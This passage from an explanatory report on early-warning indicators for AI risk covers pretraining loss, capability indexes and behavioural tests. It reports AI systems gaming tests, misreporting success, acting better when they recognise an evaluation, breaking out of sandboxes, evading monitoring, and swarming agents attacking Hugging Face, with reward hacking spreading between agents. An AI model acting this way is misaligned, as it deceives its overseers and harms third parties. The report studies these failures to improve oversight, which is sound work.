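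3. Can anyone game it? Lakes don't try to look healthy, but a company may gain from a flattering number, and some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.
4. Does it leave enough time to act? Restoring the fishery's shoreline would have taken decades.

### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Pretraining loss* is its average error at this task, on text that developers have kept out of its training:

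loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Its *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should share this measure, because later techniques mostly harness intelligence that models gain by learning to predict. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking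 results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

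At the new pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in just over six. At the old pace, this would have taken about three years. Anyone who planned a response around the old trend would have lost most of their lead time without noticing.

Loss has the advantage that developers can calculate it before later training turns the model into a working assistant or agent. Kaplan notes that they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect the effects of *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. The table uses figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's argument. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

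| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

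An important change can therefore happen while the loss barely changes. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet according to the programmer Willison (2026), small improvements in GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 crossed "an invisible capability line" and made many harder coding problems solvable.

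The link is also weak in the other direction, since nobody knows which abilities a given loss will bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on Pachocki's scale. Pachocki concedes this for future abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that he does not know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68 on that scale, and that developers may not be testing for them.

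Part of the difficulty is that text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据*, lists this unknown floor among the limitations Pachocki concedes, because small improvements may matter much more near it. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable error if the floor is at 0.3, but 38% if it is at 0.6.

### Is the break in the loss real?

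The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI used only a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for this. That change came long before the break in February 2026, so it could have distorted the earlier trend but could hardly have caused the break by itself.

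In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) accepts the break but suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years before March 2026. It may then have applied two years of research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and gw's guesses put the model at 0.76 in about late summer 2026. Spread evenly over that period, the fall from 0.91 is only about 0.04 a year.

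The next few models should help settle this. OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again if the company was catching up, but keep falling at the new pace or faster if AI has permanently sped up the research. Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept improving while OpenAI's was nearly flat. gw's explanation roughly predicts this, but leaves some of Anthropic's speed-up unexplained.

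Developers can also change the loss without changing the model much. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan objects that the loss depends on how a company arranges the training and formats the test, and that a limit on loss could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The loss also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If two models predict a long word with the same total error of 1.8, the one that splits it into two tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, and the one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.6. Davidmanheim warns that such a difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the error by the number of characters would solve this, but each company also measures its loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the losses fall, not their levels.

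### Capability indexes and task time horizons

A capability index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the usual method. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, which is how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

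1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results, which lets analysts compare models that took different tests, as long as enough tests overlap. Epoch AI scales its scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

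A *time horizon* measures AI capability in human working time, which is easier to understand. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's 50% horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing.

Both measures have risen faster in recent years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and that METR's horizon has grown 40% faster since October 2024. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

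Longer horizons are harder to measure. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks that it often fails, so they need longer tasks as models improve. People may take days or weeks to complete these tasks, and some people never finish. METR's update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Open-ended work is harder to score because a person has to judge the result.

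*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the results depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of ten hours might really be about four hours or 23 hours. If horizons double every four months, that error equals almost five months of progress in either direction. Horizons therefore measure the pace of AI progress much more reliably than current AI capability, and a developer who planned to stop at a particular horizon might stop several months late.

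Making a task ten times longer doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI models and finds that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily, so it is much easier for a model to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does, so claims that a new model is a big leap or that progress is exponential depend partly on the choice of scale.

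### How well the scores carry over to real work

A solution can pass an automatic test and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its rougher research, describes a check of software changes that AI agents wrote and that passed the tests in a popular benchmark. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them.

Such a stricter standard can greatly shorten a horizon. Suppose an agent has a ten-hour horizon, and its odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. If people would accept 70% of the solutions that pass, the agent has at least an even chance of producing acceptable work only on tasks of up to four hours. If they would accept only half, the agent would have to pass every time to have an even chance, so its horizon would be close to zero. The share people would accept probably varies with the length and kind of task.

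AI also does worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America describes tests in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and companies have concentrated on these areas. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures, all three based heavily on mathematics and programming. On the fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, progress stayed on a straight line.

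The success rate that matters depends on the danger. With the same ten-hour horizon and the same assumption about odds, an agent would succeed 1% of the time on tasks that take a person about 1,000 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take about six minutes. A company handing its research over to AI may need 99% reliability, but 1% may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times, or for an AI system that nobody is watching closely.

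### Why the indexes show no break in 2026

If losses really began to fall much faster in February 2026, one might expect capability scores to have started rising faster too. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a change in trend at that time.

A change of scale alone can't explain this, because a smooth one can bend a curve but can't remove a sharp corner. If capability depended only on loss, the corner should therefore appear in both. In a note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggest that the scores also depend on how well a model uses its output, for example by reasoning at length before it answers. Models can improve at this while their loss hardly changes, and neither index limits how much text they can produce.

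Suppose that in one year a company's models gain 12 points from better use of output and 3 from better prediction. The next year they gain 4 and 11. The index rises by 15 points in both years, but the loss falls much faster in the second. METR offers this as a possible explanation and points out that the balance between the two sources of improvement has varied across OpenAI's models.

Measurement error could also hide a small break in the trend. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, at 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out 14 months apart and differ by 20 points, so the range covers about five months of progress at that pace. A speed-up of a quarter would have added only about 3 points in nine months, while a sevenfold speed-up would have been obvious.

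The most useful measure for finding a threshold depends on which of the two kinds of improvement brings it closer. If, as Pachocki thinks, better prediction creates abilities that later training only brings out, the loss gives the earlier warning and the steady indexes are falsely reassuring. If the danger comes mainly from agents that can work on a problem for days, the indexes and horizons are more relevant. Nobody has yet shown which is true, and the answer may differ between thresholds.

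### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct indicator of self-improvement is how much AI speeds up building better AI. In an assessment at Anthropic, METR found that the company's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but cited no decisive evidence, and that METR's broader estimate was very uncertain.

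Outsiders can check little of the published assessment, which Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that Anthropic let METR share almost none of the relevant data. After redrawing the published graph, dprkay sees a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a moderate speed-up fits the graph quite well.

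In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the speed-up in Anthropic's progress in late 2025 could be a delayed gain from training models to reason at length, rather than an effect of AI assistance. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's progress has doubled in speed only once.

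These explanations fit much the same past scores but imply different future progress. A late gain from reasoning would leave progress at a higher but steady speed. If AI assistance is the main cause, each better model should speed up the next, and progress should keep accelerating. The 1.9-fold figure is useful evidence that something has changed, but it can't show whether a feedback loop has become strong.

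Measures of activity are even easier to misread. Anthropic reported that its staff add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this plausibly makes individual researchers a little more than twice as productive. Research also needs good ideas, computing power and time for experiments to finish, which more code doesn't supply. A company could raise the amount of code by asking for more of it.

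### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Better AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, much as nutrients in the shallow lake make its bed release more nutrients. This feedback loop is the closest counterpart in AI to an ecological tipping point. While the loop is weak, progress depends on people continually adding chips and researchers, but if it becomes strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even if they add nothing more.

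In a July 2026 discussion in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham consider whether the feedback could become self-sustaining. In a simple model, the answer depends on two numbers. The first, s, is the percentage by which research speeds up when AI capability rises by 1%. The second, r, is the percentage by which capability rises when the total research ever done grows by 1%. A low r means new ideas are getting much harder to find.

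Each new doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but AI now does the research 2^s times as fast. If the number of chips and researchers stays the same, each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − s)

times as long as the one before. This is less than 1, so that progress accelerates, only if r × s is greater than 1. The table assumes that r is 1.5 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

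| s | r × s | Length of the first three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 12, 15.5, 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 12, 13.5, 15.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 12, 10.9, 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 12, 9.5, 7.6 |

Whether the loop is self-sustaining thus depends on r × s. Knowing that AI has doubled the speed of research isn't enough, because s concerns how much more the next improvement will add, and r concerns how much harder the next discovery will be. The clearest evidence would be equal gains in capability coming faster and faster while the supply of chips and researchers stayed constant.

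No leading company is holding these constant, so analysts have to estimate what progress would have been without the additions. An error in that estimate could easily make 0.75 look like 1.2. Analysts also need a scale on which a doubling of capability always means the same thing, a requirement open to Lewis's objection. Even with perfect data, the middle rows of the table would be hard to tell apart early on, because they differ by only about two and a half months after the first doubling. Little seems to happen just beyond the threshold.

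This model has a form of critical slowing down. Suppose a company's growing supplies of chips and staff would otherwise double its capability every year, and a lucky discovery gives it a lead. If r × s is below 1, the lead gradually fades because the company has used up easier discoveries sooner. The lead halves in 1 / (1/r − s) years. With r at 1.5, that is 2.7 years if s is 0.3, six years if s is 0.5 and 15 years if s is 0.6. At the threshold, where s is about 0.67, the lead never fades.

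The slowing would be almost useless as a warning. When s is 0.3, the rate of recovery k is about 0.25 a year. An estimate of k from four years of data would have a standard error of about 0.35, which is larger than k itself. AI companies also change their methods every few months, so even four years of comparable data are unlikely to exist.

### Sudden abilities and how to see them coming

Abrupt changes also happen within AI models. In *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples and then, often after a long delay, abruptly learns to solve new ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) mentions tools that track such changes by measuring how consistently a model routes information internally. These tools are meant to detect reorganisation inside the model, not slower recovery after a disturbance.

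Most of the debate has been about sudden differences between smaller and larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from smaller models' results would not predict such an ability. In a typical case, models do little better than guessing up to some size and then improve sharply. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 examples, according to Berti and colleagues.

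In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps are a "mirage" produced by the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right with probability p, its score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
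| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily at single steps, but its score on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. Scoring the steps separately would show no jump.

Later work suggests that some jumps are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a task in which a model must look up a chain of facts. Each level of difficulty requires a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored. Berti and colleagues report that smoother scores remove some jumps but not all. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some copies acquire an ability and others don't, so the average over many copies rises gradually even though each copy changes abruptly.

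A jump that comes only from the scoring can still matter in practice. If an attack needs ten steps in a row to succeed, an AI system that is 80% reliable at each step will usually fail, and one that is 99% reliable will usually succeed. The danger rises steeply, but testers can see it coming well in advance by measuring the reliability of single steps. This is close to the best case for an indicator, provided that testers know which steps the attack needs and can test them separately.

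Testers who don't know the steps can look for rare successes. Berti and colleagues list a method called PassUntil, in which a model repeats a task until it succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a test with 100 attempts will miss the ability about 90% of the time, but one with 3,000 attempts will find it about 95% of the time. This works if the success rate rises gradually from a very low level. If an ability needs a minimum number of layers, a model with fewer may fail however often it tries, and testers would see no sign of the ability until a model has it.

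## Measures of AI behaviour, and incidents as warnings

Capability tests show what a model can do. The danger also depends on what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm, so testers set up situations where it could cheat, deceive someone or break out of its limits, and count how often it does.

Unlike a lake, an AI model receives the test as part of its input, so it may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It spoils a measurement only if the model behaves differently as a result.

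*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

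### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a behavioural test has the same error rates as the imperfect test in the running example, and a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. As before, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5%.

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test with probability t, and behaves well whenever it does. It then passes with probability

m = t + 0.2(1 − t)

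and the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.72), where 0.72 is the chance that a model is safe and passes.

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 14% |
| 80% | 84% | 19% |
| 96% | 97% | 21% |

In the last row, a clean result slightly raises the probability that the model is dangerous, because dangerous models hardly ever fail the test, while safe ones sometimes fail it by accident.

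Repeating the test helps less than it would if the errors were independent, since a model that recognises one version will probably recognise the next. peralice's figures illustrate the difference. A model that cheats in 34% of runs has a 2% chance of getting through ten independent runs without cheating. If it cheats in only 7% because it recognises the test, that chance is 48%. Starting from a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and assuming that safe models never cheat, ten clean runs lower the chance of danger to 0.4% in the first case and 11% in the second.

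Bad behaviour is stronger evidence, because testers can read what the model did and rule out a false alarm. They may still have to decide how to interpret the behaviour if the model apparently thought it was in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, faced this problem after testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had given it real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but no real-world harm followed.

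In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

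### Test results at the end of 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The last row of the table doesn't automatically apply here, because the model may have considered the possibility without being convinced of it, and a safe model might consider it too. But testers can now rarely assume that the model mistook their test for real use. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to discount other results, but it doesn't directly measure the distance to a threshold.

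One of those other results looks very good. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sandbox is a closed computer environment meant to contain an agent). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

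Better training or better recognition of tests could explain this fall. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so peralice's result gives a rough idea of how much recognition might matter. If recognising the sandbox test also cut the rate to about a fifth, the rate without recognition would be about 15%, still less than half of Mythos 5's rate. But the two tests are quite different, and the model may have recognised peralice's environment as a test even without the added line. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over the same two explanations for why models newer than Mythos 5 behave better.

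The safety company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares models from different developers on *reward hacking*, getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan with some from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

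| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Such a wide spread suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models, and that a model can be highly capable without cheating. The exact rates depend on the scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie here, but on peralice's benchmark Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often, in roughly 30% of runs. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that models can't memorise them from training data, but a model could still recognise that a question looks like a test.

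Scoring can go wrong too. peralice at first thought that the automatic grader had wrongly marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. On closer inspection, peralice found that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code. AISI treats the cheating rates in its own study as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reads the transcripts may miss some cases.

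None of these rates measures the distance to a threshold. If a developer cuts cheating from 8% to 0.8% of runs while its customers start twenty times as many runs, the number of cheats doubles. More capable models could also cause more harm even at a constant cheating rate, according to an AISI warning reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

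Minor cheating may still be a sign of more serious problems, a view reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But nobody knows what rate of cheating would correspond to, say, a 1% chance of losing control.

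### Measures that may be harder to fool

Studying AI systems in real use avoids the problem of them recognising a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them, and severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2%. But people learn about the behaviour this way only after they have started relying on the agents.

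Researchers can also record the intermediate results of the calculations a model does to produce an answer. They collect these in situations where they already know what is going on, such as when they have told the model that it is in a test, and look for a pattern that distinguishes those situations from others. They can then check for the same pattern elsewhere. This may be harder to fool than a test of behaviour, because the pattern could still be present when the model gives a reassuring answer. But a pattern learned from examples of small lies might not appear when a model tells a large one.

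Anthropic has used such methods to look for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. One way to find out would be to weaken the internal pattern that goes with being tested and see whether the model behaves worse.

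Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models' tendencies may change suddenly with scale. If tendencies do change suddenly, even an accurate measurement of today's model might give no warning about the next one.

### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed

Incidents are evidence of what AI systems do outside the planned course of a test. The most important so far began in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), which two METR researchers and Greenblatt wrote after a total of six days at OpenAI, reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat for the whole evaluation,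 and that they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report finds that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Tests of the finished model would have come too late to warn of the incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development, and argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

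OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators thinks it might be the last warning people get.

The break-in showed that hundreds of agents can cooperate against the wishes of the people running them and break into another company. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could soon take over the internet, but this is a guess, because one incident can't show how far away loss of control still is.

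Whether an incident should make people stop depends on how likely it would have been if the technology were safe, meaning that it could never cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, half of dangerous technologies cause a smaller, survivable incident before any catastrophe, and people should go ahead if they put the probability that the technology is dangerous below 3.6%. Suppose they put it at 3%, and such an incident occurs. If a safe technology would have had only a 1% chance of causing one, the probability of danger rises to 61%, and they should clearly stop. If a safe technology would have had a 50% chance, the probability of danger stays at 3%.

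The incident is also one case of a small failure coming before a large one. For someone who had no prior idea how often this happens, a standard rule of probability raises the estimate from a half to two thirds, which raises the cut-off for going ahead from about 3.6% to about 5.2%. So people who think such incidents are common with harmless technology could become slightly more willing to continue, while others treat the same break-in as a reason to stop. The anthropic shadow could also bias the estimate of how often small failures come first.

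Reports from users show that small failures are much more common than large ones, but they don't show how often a small failure precedes a large one. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures.

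### Noticing a near miss and acting on it

A near miss can serve as a warning only if somebody notices it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic didn't find until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

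Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raises the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident and resumed most of its testing about two months later. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, including live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

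Fixing the cause of an incident is harder than closing the gap it exposed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. If developers release a stronger model in the meantime, the findings may come too late for that model.

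A 1974 plane crash showed why airlines need to share reports of near misses. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976, the US aviation regulator and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

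Aviation incident reports warn pilots about specific hazards, but they can't show how common a hazard is, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting. User reports about AI have the same weakness. Aviation has two advantages over AI. Aircraft change slowly, so a near miss this year is informative about next year's flights, and investigators can learn from crashes as well as near misses. In the United States, they have a legal right to the evidence. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objects that the Hugging Face investigators worked under very restrictive terms from OpenAI, and asks for access like that of the national board that investigates air crashes.

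### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face agents shared their cheats, which raises the question of how readily agents copy each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to use tricks to pass the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

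When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and its instructions against cheating were the same throughout, so a tester who examined agents only on their own would have missed most of the problem.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that agents can learn how to pass the faulty test even from a rejected cheat.

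Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was told to cheat, and 64 were told to be honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The initial 11% can't all have come from the original cheater, because it amounts to about 21 of the remaining 191 agents, and the cheater had only six neighbours. Another experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail also leads agents to cheat. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

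This kind of spreading can have its own threshold. Suppose each agent that sees a cheat has a 30% chance of copying it. If three new agents see each cheat, each cheat leads to 0.9 more on average, and the chain dies out. If four see it, each cheat leads to 1.2 more, and cheating can spread through the whole network. A company could cross this threshold by connecting more agents, without training a new model or changing how often a single agent cheats when working alone. Testers could estimate how close the threshold is by planting a harmless cheat in a small team of agents and counting the copies.

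Warnings were better at stopping cheating from spreading among agents when they came early. When the record included one cheater's unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

The cheating didn't always last or spread. When fresh agents took over a new problem with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated if the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

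It is also unclear how much spreading contributed to the real incident. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. A Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on mathematical proofs shows the process more clearly. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and fake proofs helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

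## Turning a measurement into a limit on AI development

To turn a loss figure or a cheating rate into a restraint, developers can agree on a *limit*, a level of the indicator that they commit not to pass until they meet a stated condition. They have to set the limit without knowing where the threshold is.

### How early the limit has to come

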